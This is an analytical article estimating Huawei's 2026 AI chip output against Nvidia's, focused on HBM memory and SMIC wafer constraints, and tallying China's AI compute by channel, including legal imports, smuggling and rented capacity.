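Manufacturers make HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Some dies fail testing before they can be stacked, and some stacks fail during assembly. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a SemiAnalysis study from June, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) assume that about 35 percent of dies work at CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, and that 70 percent of its eight-die stacks survive assembly, which gives an overall yield of about 25 percent. Taller stacks are harder to make. If each added die is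 equally likely to ruin a stack, the same process would complete about 59 percent of twelve-die stacks.

Suppose a factory devotes 10,000 wafers a month to the 910C for a year, with a die yield of 18 percent. It will produce about 1.7 million working dies, enough for about 860,000 chips. Each chip also needs eight HBM stacks, so a company with 2.8 million stacks can assemble only 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 will work at a packaging yield of 80 percent. More than half the working logic dies will stay in storage, and more logic wafers would not increase output.

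### The stockpile of foreign memory

The figure of 2.8 million stacks is close to what Huawei probably had left at the start of 2026. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an earlier SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), traced how China built up the stockpile. The US government announced controls on advanced HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China between those dates, out of the 11.4 million it supplied directly. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million.

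Each Ascend 910C uses eight memory stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips if none are lost in packaging or used for other products. At an 80 percent packaging yield, the same stockpile would be enough for 1.3 million.

Epoch AI estimates how many memory stacks remained by assuming that 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei, then subtracting the number Huawei used. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, an older chip with four stacks, and 610,000 910Cs, which have eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but allowing for packaging losses, Huawei would have used about 7.6 million to make them. The remaining 2.8 million could support 280,000 more 910Cs.

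Epoch AI then raises this to 430,000, because it thinks 2025 production used smuggled HBM in place of some of the stockpile. The evidence for this adjustment is much weaker. It consists of the published revenues of two distributors that allegedly sold restricted Samsung memory to China. Epoch AI treats their revenue above a baseline as smuggling and converts it to memory at $15 per gigabyte. If buyers paid three times that price, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and says to treat it as a scenario.

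### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates production separately for each source of memory. The last column below gives H100-equivalents, using Epoch's conversion of about 0.79 for each 910C and 0.51 for each 950.

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, extended by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
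| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller firm XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 880,000 |

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output at 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's compute output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, it reaches only 6 percent. The gap arises because Nvidia makes about four times as many chips and its average chip is six to seven times as powerful.

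Half of the Chinese total depends on the 950PR, and the figure of 750,000 for that chip is a reported production target, not a count of shipments. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected full-scale shipments in the second half of the year, and that even 750,000 would fall short of demand. If Huawei made 500,000 instead, its output would drop to about 750,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3 percent of Nvidia's. The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. That agreement gives the estimate some support, though both figures may rest on Huawei's own plans.

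The 950PR also accounts for most of the difference between Epoch AI's total and an earlier, much lower forecast. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They thought Huawei would make fewer chips than the 805,000 they estimated for 2025. Their forecast for chips with Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's 240,000, but they had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei designed the 950PR, a chip for prefill, around that slower memory. Designers can sometimes avoid a binding constraint this way, and a model that holds the chip's design fixed does not account for this.

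The close match between the two forecasts is partly a coincidence. A 910C needs eight HBM stacks and a 950DT needs four, so 240,000 950DTs contain fewer than 1 million stacks. Epoch AI also assumes that CXMT sells a quarter of its HBM to other Chinese chip designers.

### Output with Chinese memory alone

Epoch AI also models a case in which Huawei has no HBM except what CXMT and XMC make. The main input is SemiAnalysis's estimate that the number of wafers CXMT starts for HBM each month rises from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. In the model, Huawei receives 75 percent of CXMT's output in 2026, and this share falls to 65 percent by 2028 as other Chinese designers expand. XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

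Timing has a large effect on the 2026 estimate. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of the year, and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip. Chips finished in 2026 therefore come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, which total about 100,000 if production rises in a straight line. A full year at 30,000 a month would give 360,000. Epoch AI says the gradual ramp and the five-month delay together reduce its 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

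On this basis, Huawei makes around 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia through 2028, when its output reaches roughly 1 million H100-equivalents a year. The figure for 2026 is nearer half a percent. But the calculation counts only chips with Chinese HBM and leaves out the 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese as well. Adding the 950PR roughly quadruples the 2026 total, to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2 percent of Nvidia's output.

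Epoch AI splits the HBM-only gap into the amount of usable memory each company has and the compute it pairs with each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives the total gap in compute:

| Nvidia's output relative to Huawei's, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |
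| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

In 2026 nearly all of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia comes from the shortage of memory. Chinese factories are projected to make much more HBM by 2028, but Nvidia's chips will have far more computing power per gigabyte of memory, so Huawei gains less than the extra memory would suggest. Huawei does better in total bandwidth, and Epoch AI estimates that it will ship 1.4 percent as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028.

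Differences in HBM wafer share and yield roughly explain the elevenfold memory gap in 2028. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to produce 12 percent of the world's HBM wafers that year. With 65 percent of CXMT's wafers and all of XMC's, Huawei would have about 9 percent of the world total, roughly a fifth of the 44 percent that Epoch AI assigns to Nvidia. The remaining factor of about two reflects China's lower yields.

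The ninefold gap in compute per gigabyte is less certain, because it depends on the memory in Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, its main product for 2028. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes per chip. Early reports said 1 terabyte, while more recent ones suggest Nvidia may go as low as 192 gigabytes because HBM is scarce. Rubin Ultra has about 11 times as much compute per gigabyte as the Ascend 960DT if it carries 256 gigabytes, but less than 3 times as much if it carries 1 terabyte. Nvidia could then make only a quarter as many chips from the same supply of HBM, and the total gap would be closer to 30 times than 100 times.

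Huawei could also put less memory in each chip. The same amount of HBM would then supply more chips, which would require more logic dies, and SMIC's wafer output rather than HBM could limit production.

### How scarce are SMIC's wafers?

Patel and colleagues conservatively put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They concluded that SMIC would no longer limit Ascend production. They thought Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if HBM were unlimited. They also noted that the Chinese government had asked Washington in trade talks to relax the controls on HBM, but had not asked for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

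A rough calculation with Epoch AI's 2026 product mix mostly supports them. If SMIC made every logic die for the 1.5 million Ascends, with an 80 percent packaging yield, it would need about 11,000 wafers a month at the defect density in the phone-chip example. That is less than a fifth of its estimated capacity and leaves plenty of room for other customers. At a density that gives the 910C a yield of only 5 percent, it would need about 32,000 wafers a month, more than half its estimated capacity, which leaves much less room. The actual requirement is somewhat lower because some of the 910C dies come from a stock that TSMC made for Huawei through a proxy.

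Other companies do want those wafers. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, a July commentary in the trade publication Digitimes, Liang and Li (2026) say that this capacity constrains China more immediately than its ability to design chips. Memory could still be an even tighter limit. However, the 950PR, which accounts for half of the Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate, needs no HBM, so its production is more likely to be limited by SMIC's newest process, N+3, or by the supply of ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis's capacity figure covers several processes and does not show how many wafers N+3 can handle.

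SMIC's financial results show that its factories are busy but give little information about AI processors. The factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Revenue rose to a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, with 90.8 percent of it from China. SMIC's co-chief executive said AI-related demand had grown faster than expected. But *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, names only power-management-type chips, specialty memory and controllers. High utilisation across the whole company is therefore weak evidence that SMIC is short of wafers for Ascend.

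Analysts also had little physical evidence of SMIC's output when they made the 2025 forecasts. In October 2025, IFP noted that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. IFP thought China might not yet be making Ascend chips in volume. The 950PR has since entered mass production, using SMIC's N+3 process according to Epoch AI. Independent teardowns of a large sample of chips would help confirm where the dies and memory come from.

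Huawei may soon depend less on SMIC. Patel and colleagues describe a network of factories that they believe Huawei owns and operates, and cite reports that the network's output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. They give no measured output for these factories, so there is little basis yet for including them in a production model.

Lithography affects the quality of SMIC's chips as well as their number. Epoch AI expects that Chinese firms won't produce their own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, which would keep SMIC at a 5-nanometre-class process or worse for the rest of the decade. IFP describes Chinese tests of an immersion machine intended for 28-nanometre chips, and notes that the Dutch company ASML sold its first commercial immersion machines in 2003, fifteen years before TSMC began 7-nanometre production with much better ones. China may need less time because it already has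 foreign machines to study and a large domestic market.

American Affairs (2026) is more optimistic about China's equipment makers. It says an "era of Chinese ascendancy" in chipmaking equipment has arrived and predicts a dramatic effect on the global industry by the end of the decade. This would matter most for forecasts after 2028, because for the next two years SMIC can still use its stockpiled foreign machines. In October 2025, most Chinese buyers could also still buy some older ASML machines capable of 7-nanometre production.

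### How fast could Chinese memory output grow?

One argument for faster growth is CXMT's size. Wang and colleagues expect it to have capacity for about 350,000 DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2026, nearly as much as the American company Micron. Only 30,000 of those, about 9 percent, would be for HBM. If CXMT devoted 30 percent of the same capacity to HBM, it would start 105,000 HBM wafers a month, more than SemiAnalysis expects at the end of 2028.

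SemiAnalysis has also become more optimistic about CXMT's total capacity. In September 2025 it forecast 490,000 wafers a month in 2030, and nine months later 500,000 by the end of 2028. Better yields could also raise CXMT's HBM output. SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, reportedly has an HBM yield of around 70 percent, and CXMT could get nearly three times as many stacks from each wafer if it matched that. Huawei and CXMT are also designing custom HBM that departs from the industry standard. Wang and colleagues think this will let Huawei overcome its bandwidth disadvantage.

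So far CXMT has had little commercial reason to move production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits per wafer and, with memory prices so high, earns better margins. It brought in about 99 percent of CXMT's 2025 revenue. The prospectus for the company's share offering lists 29.5 billion yuan of planned investment and does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect government pressure to shift more wafers to HBM, and their forecast of 100,000 wafers a month in 2028 already accounts for that pressure. CXMT would also have to install equipment for converting DRAM lines to HBM. Patel and colleagues said it had not yet done this on the necessary scale in 2025.

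News from late 2026 partly supports both sides. On 28 October, Reuters reported in *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) that CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a newer generation of HBM, within two months. Reuters' sources put the yield at 20 to 30 percent, about what Wang and colleagues had assumed for the older HBM3, so CXMT may be progressing slightly faster than they expected. In testing, though, the memory performed closer to HBM3 than to SK Hynix's HBM3E.

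CXMT's decision to begin production at such a low yield suggests that its customers are desperate for memory. Reuters also reported that Chinese chipmakers were paying several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial channels, and that Huawei and three smaller designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose. Because companies are paying these higher costs, this is stronger evidence of a memory shortage than a capacity model can provide.

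Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported on 25 November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. If that is right, Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM looks too high, unless CXMT or XMC has been supplying Huawei without disclosing it. Cutting the estimate to zero would lower Huawei's total by about 120,000 H100-equivalents, to 3.3 percent of Nvidia's. The effect on 2027 forecasts could be larger, because they are based on the ramp being already well under way.

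CXMT's third-quarter revenue was 118.71 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times what it was a year earlier, according to the Global Times article *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). Its chief executive credited higher capacity, a faster ramp-up at its factories and rising prices, and said that better yields had reduced costs. These results cover all of CXMT's memory, so they don't show that its HBM yield has improved, but they do mean that it can afford to expand HBM production at a loss.

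### Smuggling and the outlook to 2030

Smuggled memory could add a good deal to Huawei's output. Wang and colleagues say Chinese firms still obtain foreign HBM3 through offices and partner companies in third countries. Some of it arrives in partly assembled modules that are legal to ship to China, where firms remove the HBM and repackage it with Chinese logic dies.

Epoch AI tests an extreme case for 2028, in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to it. Huawei's output would then rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. The scenario also assumes that SMIC could supply logic dies for eleven times as many chips, which nobody has shown it can do.

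Epoch AI uses an optimistic estimate of 2 million DRAM wafers a month for Chinese memory makers in 2030, compared with other forecasts of around 1.4 million, and assumes that 30 percent of the wafers go to HBM. That is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028. Nvidia's output will almost certainly grow between 2028 and 2030, so Huawei's output would be a smaller percentage of Nvidia's in 2030. The calculation assumes that every chip is an Ascend 980 with 384 gigabytes of memory, a specification Huawei has not published. Halving the memory per chip would roughly double the number of chips, if SMIC could make enough dies.

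Even so, an output of 15 million H100-equivalents would be about 17 times Huawei's 2026 production and well over half of Nvidia's. Huawei could remain far behind Nvidia and still make enough chips for several very large AI projects.

### Why published shares range from 1 to 5 percent

In his December 2025 analysis, McGuire multiplied an assumed number of chips by their performance, without modeling wafers or memory. His high case assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. This case produced his best-known result, that Huawei's compute output would equal 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. His median case assumed half as many chips, which put the figure at under 3 percent, falling to 1 percent by 2027.

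McGuire's high case for 2025, 800,000 chips, was close to the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues had already estimated, although he described it as twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI's later figure is also 800,000. For 2027, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make only Ascend 950s. If half of the 4 million chips were 960s, which are now due from early that year, Huawei's share would be 3 percent instead of 2.

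IFP's estimate of 1 to 2 percent for 2026 uses a different denominator, comparing Huawei with all American chip designers, including Google, Amazon, AMD and Intel. In 2025 Nvidia was using 63 percent of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, a method of packaging AI chips. IFP assumed that the other designers got as much compute as Nvidia from each unit of packaging, so it divided its estimate for Nvidia by 0.63. For 2026 this gave 6.89 million B300-equivalents for all the designers, up from 4.34 million for Nvidia alone.

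IFP took its range for Huawei from two outside forecasts. SemiAnalysis provided the lower figure, 62,000 B300-equivalents, which assumed that Huawei would be limited to Chinese HBM. Bloomberg provided the upper figure, 160,000. The table converts the three analyses to H100-equivalents and shows each share on both bases, using 63 percent as Nvidia's share of the American total throughout.

| 2026 estimate | Huawei, H100-equivalents | Published comparison | Published share | Share of Nvidia alone | Share of all US designers |
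|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 880,000 | Nvidia, 23 million | Under 4% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| McGuire, high case, December 2025 | about 1.3 million | Nvidia, about 32 million | 4% | 4% | 2.5% |
| IFP, October 2025 | 235,000 to 606,000 | All US designers, 26.1 million | 1–2% | 1.4–3.7% | 0.9–2.3% |

When all three estimates use the same denominator, the top of IFP's range is close to the McGuire and Epoch AI figures. McGuire and Epoch AI give similar ratios, but McGuire's implied quantities for both companies are about 40 to 50 percent higher than Epoch AI's. This difference cancels in the ratio but would affect an estimate of how much compute China can make in a year.

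Converting between units also adds some error. IFP counts one B300 as about 3.8 H100s. By Nvidia's published specifications for dense arithmetic, a B300 equals 3.4 H100s based on its 4-bit speed and 2.3 based on its 8-bit speed.

Two similar figures for memory also measure different things. IFP calculated that the United States and its partners would make 70 times as much HBM as China in 2026, a ratio that compares CXMT with the rest of the world. Epoch AI's figure of 73 times compares the usable HBM available to Nvidia with the Chinese HBM available to Huawei.

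Eight months later, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), testimony to a US Senate committee on 11 June 2026, repeated IFP's estimate that Huawei would probably make only 1 to 2 percent as much compute as the United States that year. The lower end of that range still relied on a forecast made before Huawei had started mass production of the 950PR.

Comparing only Huawei with American companies understates China's output. The main other Chinese designers include Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren. IFP cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that all Chinese designers other than Huawei together made half as much as Huawei in 2025, while Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of Chinese AI compute implies they made a quarter as much. Applying these ratios to Epoch AI's figure for Huawei gives a Chinese total of 1.1 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026. All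 American designers together would make about 37 million if Nvidia still accounts for 63 percent of their total, so China's share would be 3 to 4 percent.

If the other Chinese designers expanded, some of their growth would reduce Huawei's output, because they use the same scarce HBM and many of them also need SMIC's wafers. American designers also compete for HBM and for capacity at TSMC, but the supply available to them is much larger. On these figures, Google, Amazon, AMD and the other American companies besides Nvidia would make about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2026, roughly ten times as many as all Chinese designers combined.

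## Compute in hand: estimates from sales, imports and installed clusters

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. China's position looks better when analysts count the chips it already has, because about 10 percent of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 ended up there. Chinese companies bought some of it legally from American designers, smuggled some, and had some made in Taiwan through a front company. The 10 percent excludes the compute they rent in other countries.

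### Methods and their blind spots

The simplest method divides a company's revenue from a chip by the chip's price. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) describes how Epoch AI does this for each major designer. Epoch takes Huawei's volumes from outside analysts, so its Huawei figures are not an independent check on the production estimates. Price is the less certain of the two inputs. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) gives a reported price of about $27,000 for Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 online in the United States, and large customers negotiate discounts. Dividing the same revenue by $34,000 instead of $27,000 gives about a fifth fewer chips. Revenue is also recorded by buyer, which may be a trading company or a cloud provider in a third country, so it doesn't always show who uses the chips.

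Customs records track physical shipments of chips. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, and *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that Epoch AI uses this to trace where they go. Many chips cross several borders before reaching a data centre, so analysts have to avoid double counting. Smugglers may also mislabel chips, which comparing both countries' records of the same trade can expose. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz). Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the importer has less reason to hide them than the exporter does. But customs offices differ in how they record goods in transit, so the gap alone does not prove smuggling.

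Registers of known clusters miss most of the world's compute. *US vs China*, a website that reuses Epoch AI's register, puts the register's coverage at 10 to 20 percent of global cluster performance. In March 2025 the register listed 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China. Around that time, Chinese companies had legally bought more than 460,000 H100-equivalents of foreign chips, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The register's total for China was less than a quarter of those legal purchases alone. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) therefore treats Chinese cluster data as a lower bound.

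Satellite images can reveal sites that their owners don't discuss. In an image from August 2026, Epoch AI identified coloured motion artifacts on the cooling-tower fans of a Huawei building in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, a sign that the building was running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's power for computing equipment at 170 megawatts, based partly on its cooling equipment, and its compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents. An image cannot show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI assumes a mixture of Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs at Horinger, which gives about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At a second site in the region, it assumes only 910Cs and gets about 560. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts that site at 123,000 H100-equivalents and says the chips are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". For American sites, analysts can also read building permits, but a company may build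 less than its permit allows or leave the halls half empty.

None of these methods handles retired chips well. ChinaTalk, for example, makes no deduction for chips that have burnt out. The error is probably small, because most of the world's AI chips are new. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* calculates that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If growth were steady at that rate, the latest year would account for 60 percent of all compute sold to date (1 − 1/2.5). Early failures could matter more in China, since Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips and Ascend chips are less reliable.

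Idle chips are currently a bigger problem. Hundreds of thousands of H200s meant for Chinese customers are in Hong Kong, and whether to count them in China's stock depends on what the estimate is for.

### China's channels of acquisition

ChinaTalk's analysis is the most complete public count by channel. It covers purchases up to about the end of 2025.

| Channel | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
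|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Compute rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Without rented compute, the total is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1.9 million. A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article cited a Chinese government speech claiming 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the figure refers to dense 16-bit arithmetic, which the comment does not specify.

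A second ChinaTalk article under the same title estimated how much compute Chinese AI companies would need for the work they do, and also reached 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished. But the second analyst describes the method as partly guesswork, and the match may be luck.

**Legal imports.** Until October 2022 Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chip, the A100, and ChinaTalk estimates that they bought about 198,000. Nvidia then designed chips that fell just within each new version of the US rules. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before the US restricted those chips too. Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million of the next chip, the H20, by April 2025.

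An H20 has only about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, so those 1.5 million chips amount to 224,000 H100-equivalents. This explains much of why China has 18 percent of the world's AI chips, according to 何, but about 10 percent of its compute. But the H20 has high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running trained models.

Other counts of legal imports differ considerably. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, put purchases of A800s and H800s at 790,000, more than three times ChinaTalk's figure. Before Washington stopped the sales, the report also projected 1.9 million H20s and related chips for 2024 and 2025. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) put legal deliveries of Nvidia chips at about one million in 2024 alone, consistent with ChinaTalk's total for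 the H20.

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese designers, with 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold the second-most chips, an estimated 470,000, but they equal only 70,500 H100-equivalents. TSMC made a large share of Huawei's dies in Taiwan, so much of this compute would fail a strict test of indigenous production, although ChinaTalk calls all of it homegrown.

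US rules barred TSMC from making such dies for Huawei. According to Blablová and Rahman, TSMC made them officially for another Chinese company, Sophgo, until reverse engineering showed that they matched the dies in the Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities, and says it followed the rules. Blablová and Rahman put the quantity at over 2 million dies, while RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts it at about 3 million, which RAND counts as about a million H100-equivalents. Three million dies would yield that total if every die ended up in a finished chip, since a 910B has one die and about a third of an H100's performance.

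Huawei has not turned all of these dies into chips. The 910Bs and 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count contain about 1.9 million logic dies, so RAND's 3 million would have covered them all and left more than a million for losses and later production. This fits the teardowns that IFP cited in 2025, which all found TSMC dies. It also means adding RAND's million to Huawei's output would count the same dies twice.

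Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the compute inside China. Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways, using simulations that repeatedly draw random values for each uncertain input.

The first estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI discounts these allegations for error and for chips that never arrived in China, then scales the result up for undetected smuggling. It uses a median detection rate of 25 percent, based partly on studies of tax evasion, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent. This gives a median of 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of black-market vendors in China by the chips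 each sells in a year, for a median of 700,000. Combining the two estimates raises the median and narrows the interval.

Two cases supply nearly 90 percent of the evidence for the first estimate. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China. The second, weaker case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could locate about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) reports that Shuwei Shao, who heads a Chinese electronics company that worked with Megaspeed, was federally indicted in December.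 His prosecution may eventually settle part of the question.

Earlier estimates are lower. CNAS (2025) put smuggling in 2024 at a median of 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counts about a quarter more chips than ChinaTalk but nearly 50% more compute, because it assumes that more of the chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwells. The three estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took its assumptions about vendors largely from CNAS. They are also sensitive to single events. The Supermicro news alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

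Newer reports suggest larger amounts. On 4 December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, based on SemiAnalysis's data. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. That is twice Epoch AI's median but within its interval, and the new figure may include most of another year's smuggling. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) describes a network that supplied Chinese companies with Nvidia chips or access to their computing power. It does not establish how much hardware physically entered China, so the $7.5 billion can't be added to a smuggling total.

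**Rented compute** is the largest and least certain channel in ChinaTalk's count. Chinese companies can generally rent chips outside China legally, and cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to them. ChinaTalk's estimate depends most on a cluster that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, narrows the amount only to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

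ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use this capacity for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That reason seems weak, since the chips in a training run must exchange data quickly with one another, but the engineers who start the run can be far away. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a more serious obstacle.

### How many H200s reached China

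Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 150,000 to 600,000. About 60 percent would be legally imported H200s, which Washington had just agreed to license, and about 25 percent would be domestically produced Ascends. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through proxies. The forecast excludes rented compute.

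The H200 share comes to 192,000 B300-equivalents. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so if one B300 equals 2.3 to 3.8 H100s, the forecast implied roughly 440,000 to 730,000 H200s. That range was plausible at the time, since IFP reported in March that Chinese companies had ordered over 2 million H200s, that Nvidia might have about 950,000 in stock, and that US rules could permit exports of up to a million.

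Beijing held back most of the H200 chips, and the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. A week later, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*.

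Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It then stopped shipping and said it had no plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips. AsiaOne also carries a Reuters report that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. Washington had approved ten companies, so the two figures are compatible if most of the ten received that many, or if some of the chips Nvidia sold are still outside the mainland.

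Reuters reported another 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's approval. At $27,000 each, they would be worth $16 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's reported sales to China for the quarter, so most of them are either still Nvidia's stock or appear elsewhere in its accounts. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* says that Hong Kong lacks the power to run the chips, and at 700 watts each they would draw 420 megawatts, not counting cooling.

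Putting 89,000 H200s into Grunewald's forecast and leaving the other parts unchanged reduces the total to between 150,000 and 170,000 B300-equivalents, at the very bottom of the interval. But the forecast implied about 80,000 B300-equivalents of domestically produced Ascends, while Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents this year, or 230,000 to 380,000 B300-equivalents. Using that figure brings the total back up to between 300,000 and 470,000. This may count some chips twice, because Epoch AI's figure includes Ascends with TSMC dies, which Grunewald counted separately. Some of Huawei's chips will also still be in warehouses at the end of the year.

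The forecast's total may therefore be about right, with Huawei supplying most of what Grunewald expected from Nvidia. Grunewald was also nearly right about how many H200s would be available, since about 690,000 have been delivered or stored. If Beijing released the stored chips, China would have roughly a third more compute inside its borders than at the end of 2025.

### Shares of the world's compute

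| Estimate | Date | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | May 2025 | Total compute capacity | 77% | 12% |
| IFP | March 2026 | Compute deployed in the country | about 75% | Not given |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | End of 2025 | Frontier AI compute | about 75% | Not given |
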